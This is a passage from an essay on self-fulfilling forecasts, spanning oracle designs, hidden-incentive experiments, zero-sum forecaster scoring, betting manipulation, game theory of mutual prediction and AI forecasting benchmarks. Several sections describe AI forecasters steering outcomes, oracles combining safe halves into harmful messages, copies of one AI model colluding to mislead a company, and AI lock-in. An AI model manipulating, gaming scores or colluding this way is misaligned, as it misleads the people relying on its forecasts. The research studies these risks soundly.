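The design has practical drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only 100 of every 10,000 questions. Someone must also be able to check the hidden answers, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment without reading the forecast. And after the device hides an answer, nobody may ask another oracle the same question. Otherwise the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which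 may influence them just as much. That rule would be hard to keep where many people consult many AI forecasters. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the oracle's model of the world, so no real answers are lost, but the result then depends on that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggested an oracle that can choose only from a short list of harmless answers. People read all its answers, so if it names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true. Several of these oracles may also cooperate to cause harm. If one supplies the first half of a message and another the second, and they are rewarded only after the message is complete, they may combine two safe halves into a harmful message.

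### The Predict-O-Matic

These designs assume an oracle that will manipulate people to get a high score. Writers on the forum LessWrong have discussed whether a forecasting machine could give self-fulfilling answers without any such aim. Abram Demski posted "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" there in October 2019, and the name of its imaginary machine became the usual name for such a system. John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes several ways the Predict-O-Matic could come to give such answers.

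Suppose the machine forecasts by writing many stories about the future and discarding the implausible ones. It has learned from its record that its published forecasts nearly always come true, so it treats any story in which one fails as implausible. Someone asks it about the bank where 20 depositors will withdraw regardless and the other 980 will withdraw only if they expect more than 300 withdrawals. It writes a story for every forecast from 0 to 1,000. It discards the story in which it forecasts 200, for example, because only 20 people withdraw. The only stories left are those in which it forecasts 20 or 1,000 withdrawals, because those forecasts come true. The machine has no goal of causing a bank run, but one of the two remaining stories contains one, and publishing the forecast from that story would cause it.

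Maxwell argues that withholding information about the machine from the machine itself would not be enough, because it might reason in the same way about another forecaster with a good record. If people keep asking the same question and each answer accounts for their reaction to the last, the answers may also settle at a fixed point, where the answer comes true, as happens when a bank retrains its model. In the comments he conceded that the story-writing version was not certain to happen, since a revision that fixes one part of a story can spoil another.

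His remedy is to ask the machine for a forecast on the assumption that everyone ignores this forecast and those of any similar machine, and then to ask what would follow from each action. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but is easier to use because no forecasts have to be randomly hidden. However, the machine must reason about a world in which people ignore its forecasts, although all its recent data may come from a world in which people pay attention to them.

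### Tests of hidden incentives

Most forecasting programs are trained on past data, which their forecasts can't change, so training doesn't reward steering the outcome. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether changing the training method could teach a program to steer while its goal stayed the same.

In their simplest test, a program forecasts two quantities, A and B, which vary at random around zero. The best forecast for both is always zero. But if the program forecasts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore accept a larger error on B now to make A easier to forecast later. Programs that learned in the ordinary way, by reducing their current error, didn't do this.

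The results changed when the researchers used population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and the worst fifth are regularly replaced with copies from the best fifth. Programs that had made their own future easier tended to score well and be copied, so large groups often ended up steering. Selection between programs caused this, even though no individual program was learning to plan ahead.

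In another test, a program repeatedly chose whether to give up half a point now to gain an extra point in the next round. The researchers had set it to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have made the sacrifice. But with one simple learning method, and no copying between programs, it kept making the sacrifice in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last choice, so a sacrifice tended to coincide with the extra point from the previous one, and the program credited that point to the wrong choice.

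Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site in which readers became more interested in the topics they saw and left if they disliked them. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove readers away faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left, which made the audience easy to predict. The extra steering appeared only in programs that were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weak forecasters can't gain by steering.

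As a remedy, the researchers also tried repeatedly moving programs between separate copies of the environment, so that each one's steering benefited whichever program came next. This nearly removed the behaviour in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site, which was still far simpler than a real one. A safeguard that passes a simple test may therefore not work in a richer setting.

Hudson lists other ways the incentive could return. A system might search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or it might learn from historical data and then keep the same behavior in a setting where it has information that people will react. Competition between companies could also act like population-based training, because customers would drop the forecasters whose predictions came true less often.

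### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's own remedy is to hire at least two forecasters and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others, so that the scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the company towards an easier question, the others find it easier too, and nobody gains.

Suppose two forecasters both know that the heart drug has a 50 percent chance and the skin drug 25. For each drug, the company believes the more favourable forecast, and it picks the drug that looks best. If both forecasters say 20 percent for the heart drug, the company picks the skin drug and the forecasters tie. But if either one told the truth, the company would pick the heart drug, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.09, the square of the other's error. A forecaster who exaggerated would also lose. If one of them said 60 percent for the skin drug, the company would choose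 it and the honest rival would win by about 0.12.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the company picks the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proved that any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike must be zero-sum, so a company is unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident. Forecasts for the actions it rejects may still be wrong, unless it sometimes picks at random from the actions it would find acceptable.

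Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, for a simulated user who tended to choose the action with the best forecast. He let training account for a forecast's effect on the user's choice. Networks trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the user took, but their forecasts for all eight actions got worse and the user's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's benefit kept growing. In another experiment, zero-sum training on two differing forecasts from the same network removed steering the network had already learned, and did so faster than ending the reward for steering. He calls the setting a toy environment and says the method needs tests on real data.

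The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances. Suppose one of them mistakenly gives the heart drug 40 percent and the skin drug 45. If a better-informed rival tells the truth, the company picks the heart drug and the rival wins by 0.01. If the rival instead says 40 percent for the heart drug, the company picks the skin drug and the rival wins by 0.04. The rival again gains by steering, because it knows where the other forecaster is most wrong. Hudson's networks still gave honest forecasts when they had slightly different information, but he leaves the general case open.

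Collusion is a different problem. Because the scores add up to zero, no agreement between two forecasters can raise both scores. One of Hudson's theorems also covers groups that change their reports together to improve their scores, but not forecasters who want something besides a high score. If both would like the company to choose the skin drug, they can both say 20 percent for the heart drug and tie at zero, as two honest forecasters would. Each would only have to pass up the 0.09 it could gain by breaking the agreement, which might be easy for two copies of one AI model.

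### Markets, bettors and prophets

People have the same incentives. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, begins with the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted Nineveh's destruction and was surprised when its people repented and the city survived. He then describes the economist Alex Tabarrok's modern version, in which politicians hold back warnings of disaster because of how people will respond to the warnings and to expensive precautions. If the precautions work, the warning looks mistaken, as the Imperial projections did to their critics. A politician whose reputation depends on being right therefore has a reason to warn only of disasters that nobody will prevent.

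In a decision market, people bet on what will happen under each option that a company or government is considering. The decision maker takes the option with the best price and cancels the bets on the others. Traders profit by making prices more accurate, so the drug example applies here too. If the market prices the heart drug at 40 percent and the skin drug at 45, a trader who knows the true chances could push the heart drug's price down to 20 and correct the skin drug's to 25. The company would then choose the skin drug, on which she has the most to gain, and cancel her losing bet on the heart drug.

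In 2011 Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that the market can prevent this by choosing at random, giving every option some chance and increasing the winnings and losses on unlikely ones. If the company would pick the heart drug only one time in 100, the market multiplies the winnings and losses on that drug by 100. But the company must then sometimes take an option it believes is bad, and Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when the option is bad enough.

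Ordinary prediction markets, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, let people buy a contract that pays a dollar if some event happens. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader is a small part of such a market, its price will be close to a fixed point. That result concerns traders who influence events only through the price. A trader who can cause the event directly can profit without misleading anyone. Ten thousand contracts bought at 5 cents cost $500 and pay $10,000 if the event happens, so the trader has a good reason to cause it if doing so costs much less than the $9,500 profit.

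Two recent cases show how little effort it can take to steer the outcome of a bet. In October 2025 the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words, including "Bitcoin" and "staking", because people had bet on whether anyone would say them during the call. He decided the bets in a few seconds, though there was no sign that he had bet himself. The following month, American prosecutors charged two baseball pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with taking bribes to throw particular pitches badly so that gamblers could win bets on them. Both pleaded not guilty.

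Bettors can also try to change the record of an event. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military reporter at *The Times of Israel*, wrote that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed his account of a missile strike that a Polymarket bet depended on. In April the French weather service Météo-France filed a police complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, after sudden jumps in its readings had paid off for bettors. All these bets concerned something that one person could control or misreport. A bet on a country's inflation rate would be much harder to rig.

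Moving the odds costs even less than changing the event. In August 2026 the Thai news site bangkokbiznews reported experts' warnings that a few hundred dollars can shift these markets, which journalists, investors and voters increasingly consult. Shifting the odds doesn't directly change the event, but a candidate falsely shown as the favourite might gain some votes through the bandwagon effect. In the polling studies, effects of this kind were mostly small.

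### How far a search engine can steer

A search engine's ranking is a forecast of what its users want, and users react to it by clicking. *Performative power* is how much a company can change people's behaviour through its choice of algorithm. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured it without the search companies' help, using a browser extension they wrote. The extension sometimes rearranged the results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months it collected about 57,000 searches by more than 80 people.

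When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42 percent of its clicks. When it moved the result down two places, the result lost more than half. When advertisements or shopping boxes also appeared above it, it lost 66 percent. The effect on Microsoft's Bing seemed even larger, but the participants used Bing too seldom for a precise estimate. If people had clicked only on what they already wanted, the order would have made no difference. *Performative Power* (2022) gives an earlier, smaller estimate for advertisements, using data from another study to calculate that an advertisement in the top position gets 21 percent more clicks than it would in second place.

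The researchers chose this experiment because of a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for pushing rival price-comparison services down Google's search results and displaying Google's own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The experiment imitated both changes. The researchers treat their figures as a lower bound on Google's power because they tested only a few modest rearrangements.

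The study had few participants, and a click is a small decision, but the result shows why clicks are a poor test of a search engine's accuracy. If two pages are equally useful, the one the engine ranks higher will get more clicks and seem to deserve its rank, much as the police records seemed to confirm a wrong crime forecast.

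## Forecasters who forecast each other

Morgenstern's favourite argument against forecasting came from Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to escape to the Continent. As it pulls out, he sees Professor Moriarty on the platform and assumes that Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and stop at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover, and so on without end.

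### The odds of catching Holmes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the problem in their 1944 book on game theory. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, quotes their analysis, which gives each outcome a value to Moriarty and assumes that Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
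| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If either man always chose the same station, the other could exploit it, so both have to choose at random. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty averages 100q − 50(1 − q). If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Moriarty averages 100(1 − q). Holmes will pick the station that gives Moriarty the lower average, so Moriarty does best by making the two averages equal. That happens at q = 0.6, where he averages 40 whatever Holmes does. By the same reasoning, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, which holds Moriarty to an average of 40 wherever he goes.

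With these odds, the men meet 48 percent of the time. Moriarty goes to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury 36 percent of the time, and Holmes escapes to the Continent 16 percent of the time. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* compares this with both men tossing fair coins, in which case Holmes dies half the time. Holmes would do worse still if Moriarty knew he was tossing a coin, because Moriarty would then go to Dover every time and average a payoff of 50.

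Publishing the equilibrium odds does not change them. If a newspaper gave Holmes a 60 percent chance of getting off at Canterbury, Moriarty would do equally well at either station and would have no reason to change his plans. If it printed 70 percent, Moriarty would stop at Canterbury, and Holmes, expecting this, would stay on the train. So 60 percent is the only fixed point. Morgenstern was right that nobody can reliably forecast where Holmes will get off, because even someone who knew everything except how the dice would fall would be right only 60 percent of the time. But that person could predict that about 480 of 1,000 such chases would end in Holmes's death.

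Even the inventors of game theory found this distinction awkward. In a footnote that Carter quotes, they wrote that Holmes was "as good as 48% dead" when his train left London. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. They thought this complete victory somewhat misleading because the odds favoured Moriarty. Carter replies that Holmes must end up either alive or dead, and that the story is consistent with game theory. Holmes's escape at Canterbury had a 36 percent chance, so it is not surprising.

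### Learning to predict an opponent

Holmes and Moriarty could calculate the odds because each knew what the other wanted and how well he could reason. Most people have to learn what an opponent will do by watching. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described conditions under which this works. Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, the complete rule for what the other will do after any history of play. Each updates those beliefs after every round and always plays the best reply to them. If both initially gave some probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, they eventually forecast each other correctly, and play comes close to an equilibrium.

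Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate a grain of truth with the prisoner's dilemma. For example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round. Now suppose the game repeats, and each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect forever after that. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then defect first. That reply is itself a strategy of the kind both players expected, so both players' beliefs contained a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on.

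If the players also consider "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply to this wider set of strategies is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because working out a best reply to many strategies usually takes more computing power than any of those strategies use.

Nachbar (1996) stated this difficulty as a theorem in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, which *Econometrica* published in 1997. His main example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a coin every time. An obvious best reply is to watch the first round, assume the other player will keep repeating that move, and exploit it in every later round.

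If both do this, whoever loses the first round wins every round after it. For example, if the first player opens with heads and the second with tails, the first switches to tails to match, while the second plays tails again, expecting more heads, and loses. Having now seen both heads and tails, the second player can only conclude that the opponent is tossing a coin. Every choice is equally good against a coin-tosser, so the second player has no reason to change and loses every round from then on.

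Allowing for more strategies doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar asks for a set of strategies that treats both players alike, doesn't depend on the payoffs, includes some without any randomness, and includes obvious variants of its members, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped. He then asks for two things at once. Each player should be able to learn to predict any strategy in the set, and each should have a best reply in the set. His proof that no beliefs allow both runs roughly as follows:

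1. Take any non-random strategy in the set. The set also contains an opposing strategy that beats it in every round.
2. A player who can learn to predict that opposing strategy would stop losing to it.
3. So the original strategy isn't a best reply, and neither is any other non-random strategy in the set.
4. A random strategy can be a best reply only if the non-random strategies it mixes are best replies too, and the set includes at least one of those.

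Adding more complicated strategies to the set makes the best reply even more complicated. If the set contains every possible strategy, it contains the best replies, but then nobody can learn to predict every strategy in it, because for any method of prediction there is a strategy that does the opposite of what it predicts.

The theorem covers two-player games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. The players must also care little enough about later rounds, although for matching pennies and many other games the theorem holds however patient they are. Nachbar extends it to a wider class of games in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), but he writes only that prediction may fail, not that it must. Norman points out in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players only need to predict opponents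 who play well, not every opponent they can imagine. Under that weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach equilibrium in many games, including ones in which both sides want to coordinate.

### When players don't know what the other wants

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

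Suppose B loses a dollar's worth of enjoyment if she buys either an ice cream or a milkshake, and values the chips at $1 and the coke at $1.10. If she thinks there is a 45 percent chance that A will show heads, she should show heads for certain. If she thinks the chance is 55 percent, she should show tails for certain. The two choices are equally good for her only if the chance is exactly 20/41, about 48.8 percent.

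A rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent between heads and tails. B's forecast depends on the rounds played so far, and there are only finitely many possible histories of any given length, whereas her tastes could lie anywhere on a continuous scale. The chance that any of these forecasts leaves her exactly indifferent is therefore zero, so she always shows heads or tails for certain, and so does A. But if both were good forecasters, each would know which side the other was about to show, and whoever was about to lose would switch. So at least one of them is forecasting badly.

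This version of the argument covers players who care only about the current round. Most of the paper extends it to patient players, who might follow elaborate patterns over many rounds. The theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and in every equilibrium both players randomize over all their actions. Before play starts, a small random amount is added to each payoff, and each player sees only their own payoffs. If the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

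Two features of the result limit how far it applies to real forecasting. First, it depends on players who act on the tiniest difference in payoff. If B were willing to toss a coin whenever her options were within a few cents of each other, she would lose almost nothing, and the argument would no longer apply. Second, it covers only the players' own forecasts, and someone watching them may do better. Foster and Young give the example of players who assume that the opponent will show heads as often as in the past. In matching pennies, such players show heads about half the time in the long run, so an observer can forecast the average although neither player understands the other. Nachbar describes larger games in which the same method leads players into cycles that an outside analyst can see but the players can't.

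### Why an equal is harder to predict than a weaker opponent

As Lewis and Richardson pointed out about contrarians, predicting someone can mean working through their calculations. Two equally capable opponents can't both finish working through each other's, but a stronger opponent can finish working through a weaker one's. If Holmes chose by calculation instead of by dice, and Moriarty knew the method and had enough computing power to repeat it, Moriarty would get a payoff of 100 every time instead of an average of 40.

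Unlimited time doesn't break this deadlock. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives the example of two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's code. It quotes the economist Ken Binmore's observation that a universal computer can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

Even a more powerful machine has the same difficulty. Suppose a program could consult a device that instantly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which Turing proved no ordinary program can do in every case. This program could predict any ordinary program, but in general it couldn't predict another program with access to the same device.

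In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a related limit that holds under any laws of physics and with any amount of computing power. It applies to any device that someone can set up with a question about the world and that then answers yes or no, whether it predicts, observes or remembers. Suppose there are two such devices, and choosing a question for one never restricts the choice for the other. Someone asks the first whether the second will answer yes, and asks the second whether the first will answer no. Whatever they answer, exactly one of them is right. If both answer yes, for instance, the first is right and the second is wrong.

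Wolpert's result shows that two independent devices can't both be reliable about each other, although one can be. If someone asks each device whether the other will answer yes, both can still be right. Like matching pennies, the result rules out perfect answers to every question from both devices, but it allows accurate probabilities.

Dice also limit what a stronger opponent can gain. If Holmes rolls fair dice that Moriarty can't see, Moriarty averages at most 40 however powerful his computer is. More computing power helps Moriarty only if Holmes's behaviour is partly predictable. People who try to act randomly usually leave patterns, such as switching too often. If a pattern shows that Holmes is 70 percent likely to get off at Canterbury today, Moriarty can stop there and average 55.

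### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way, at least in theory, for equals to reason about each other without contradiction. They imagine an oracle, a device that programs can question and that answers immediately. It answers questions of the form "Is the chance that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" It must say yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the chance is exactly p. The researchers call the oracle reflective because the programs it is asked about can question it too.

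Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0 and the oracle would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed. The program receives only a yes or a no, not the odds with which the oracle chose it, whereas Ana, the cyclist who defied every forecast an app published, could see the forecast itself.

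Holmes and Moriarty could each ask such an oracle which station is better for him. The oracle would answer "Dover" to Moriarty 60 percent of the time and to Holmes 40 percent of the time. At those odds, each man does equally well at either station, so neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who decide this way always play an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium has an oracle that leads to it. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one the players reach.

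Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to find a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, along with the best replies of players who are uncertain which of these strategies they face. Their main result is that players who know neither the game nor their opponents get close to an equilibrium in the long run if, from time to time, they pick one of their hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and act as if it were true. The players choose at random because a player who always acts on the best current guess may never try an action that looks dangerous, and so may never find out that it is safe.

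Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game such as matching pennies, players who simply act on their beliefs also approach equilibrium. They also explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply:

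- Nachbar assumes that every random strategy in the set has a non-random counterpart there. With a reflective oracle, some random strategies have no such counterpart.
- Foster and Young assume that payoffs can differ by arbitrary amounts, so that two actions are never exactly equal in value. Here the possible payoffs are limited to what programs can compute, and the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal.

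However, no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce guesses that eventually get as close as one likes, but it can't determine when they are close enough. All the players also need the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that equilibrium arises naturally only to the extent that it is natural to give players a common one. If Holmes and Moriarty consulted different oracles, each with its own way of settling ties, their forecasts of each other could be wrong. The result shows that mutual prediction is logically possible for equals, but it leaves open how two rivals could achieve it.

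### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied players who hand their decisions to programs that can read each other. Suppose both players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, although it isn't one when the players choose for themselves without seeing each other's plans.

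The same method works for any number of players. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least the amount the others could limit that player to. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player. This adds nothing for Holmes and Moriarty, because Moriarty can guarantee himself 40 and Holmes can limit him to 40, so that is the only result any pair of programs can sustain.

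Comparing texts is fragile because an extra space is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Later researchers therefore designed programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. It can never be exploited as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

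Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they search long enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 helps explain why. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both copies cooperate would make them cooperate, because each is programmed to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both copies find it. The programs can therefore reach a conclusion, unlike Holmes and Moriarty, whose reasoning goes round in circles because each wants to be somewhere the other isn't expecting.

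Real players seldom see each other's code in full. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, copies of a cooperative program always recognize each other but detect an impostor only with probability d. An impostor earns 5 if undetected and 1 if detected, for an average of 5 − 4d. This is no better than the 3 from honest cooperation once d is at least one half. Cooperation can therefore survive with imperfect information, as long as impostors are detected often enough. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues similarly found that the more programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. When better-scoring programs also became more common over time, more transparency led to more cooperation.

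People have found it hard to write such programs in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every program received its opponent's code. Analysing code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In the next tournament, the organizers instead gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

### How well language models predict other players

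Language models have made these ideas easier to test. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs for such games that could read their opponents' code. The models wrote programs that analysed this code and adapted to it, which most entrants in 2013 had failed to do. This suggests that mutual code-reading is becoming practical, but the games are small and the programs short.

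Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction are separate skills. In a study published in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, by now an old model, play repeated games of ten rounds. In one game, the players preferred different options but earned nothing unless they chose the same one, so the fair solution was to alternate between the two. Against an opponent that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It could predict the alternation when asked, and it acted on the prediction much more when the researchers had it state what the other player would do before it chose.

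People also adjust their forecasts when they know they are facing a model. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If the others average 50, the best guess is about 33, but if the others all guess 33, it is about 22, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. In a 2025 experiment by Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes, people picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them picked zero. These players expected the models to carry the reasoning all the way to zero. Zero wins only if they are right, so a player who overrates the models can lose to one who doesn't.

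*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better defected more readily in games played only once. Theory predicts this, because defecting in a single round gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The benchmark also tested arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated play, reputations, mediators and binding contracts. Models can keep prices high without responding to each other, as some of Tran and Yu's sellers did.

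### When it pays to be predictable

Whether players want others to predict them depends on how far their interests overlap. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both gain by signalling which side they will take. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can also gain by being predictable if they can make their cooperation depend on a forecast of the other's. A program that cooperates only with cooperators gains by publishing its code, because other programs then have a reason to cooperate with it.

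When one side's gain is the other's loss, any forecast more accurate than the equilibrium odds gives the forecaster an advantage, so both sides hide their plans and choose at random. If Holmes and Moriarty could read each other's code, they would hide only the results of their random draws, because knowing that Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60 percent of the time would not help Moriarty.

In many contests, some players gain from being predicted correctly and others from being mispredicted. In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can see each other only imperfectly, cooperators want to be recognized and defectors want to pass for cooperators. Being predictable can help even in a conflict. Suppose two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but both die if neither does. If one driver visibly can't turn the steering wheel, an opponent who predicts this correctly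 will swerve. The driver who is easier to forecast has the advantage, but only if the other is good at forecasting.

These differences also matter to a third party trying to forecast the players. Someone who knows that two copies of DupocBot are playing can be certain that both will cooperate, while someone who knows everything about Holmes and Moriarty except how their dice will land can give only the odds. Cooperation can make players easier to forecast without benefiting anyone else. For example, two sellers who trust each other to keep prices high are predictable, but their customers pay more.

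## How far reflexivity limits an AI order

An AI order would forecast the behavior of people who know that it is forecasting them, and it would act on its own forecasts. AI systems are already good forecasters by human standards, but the tests that show this mostly exclude forecasts that could change the outcome.

### How well AI forecasts

The usual standard for AI forecasters is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for someone with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is president, runs a test called ForecastBench. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on them, collects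 forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, as of the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answers "50 percent" would score 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9 percent chance to every event that happened and 31.1 percent to every event that didn't would score 68.9. Their average squared error would be about 0.097, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

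The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different ones. The institute adjusts for the difference in difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that current AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws together tests on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that AI systems beat the public but trailed the best human forecasters.

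Part of the skill may also be copying. On some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters who scored worse than the price they were given and none who reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

ForecastBench hardly tests reflexivity. Half of the score comes from questions about public data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half from questions on prediction sites. Central banks don't change interest rates in response to forecasts submitted to ForecastBench. The forecasts are private in practice, so the scores measure how well AI predicts events that its forecasts don't affect. A system could win the contest and still publish a forecast of $7 to the wheat growers, even though publishing it would make the price $5.80.

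People's reactions seem harder to forecast than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what AI would look like in 2026. The essay's technical forecasts, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he worked on, forecast that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but several still compete. This is one forecaster's record, and politics is hard to forecast for reasons besides reflexivity. Still, a government mainly has to forecast political and cultural changes like the ones he got wrong.

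### What a lasting order would have to foresee

The claim that an AI order could last for a very long time once rested on thin argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his own case that this century may be the most important in history. He called his coverage of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, and in 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman published a full argument in *AGI and Lock-In*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

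Finnveden and his colleagues argue that governments change because rulers die, their successors want other things, and people forget what old laws meant. An AI order could store its goals digitally, with enough spare copies to correct any error, and its officials would not age. To settle a dispute about the meaning of a rule, the order could start up an early copy of the AI that wrote it and ask. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, no outsider could overthrow it. They conclude that it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

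If the risk of collapse is the same every year, an AI order must keep that risk below about one in ten million a year to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years. No government could do this by predicting every plot and accident, so the order would have to survive the ones it failed to predict.

But the risk doesn't have to stay constant. If it is 5 percent in the first century and halves in every century after that, the total never exceeds 10 percent. The argument depends on surprises becoming rarer, or less dangerous, as the order learns. Reflexivity is a reason to doubt this, because people who see how the order handles threats can look for one it can't handle.

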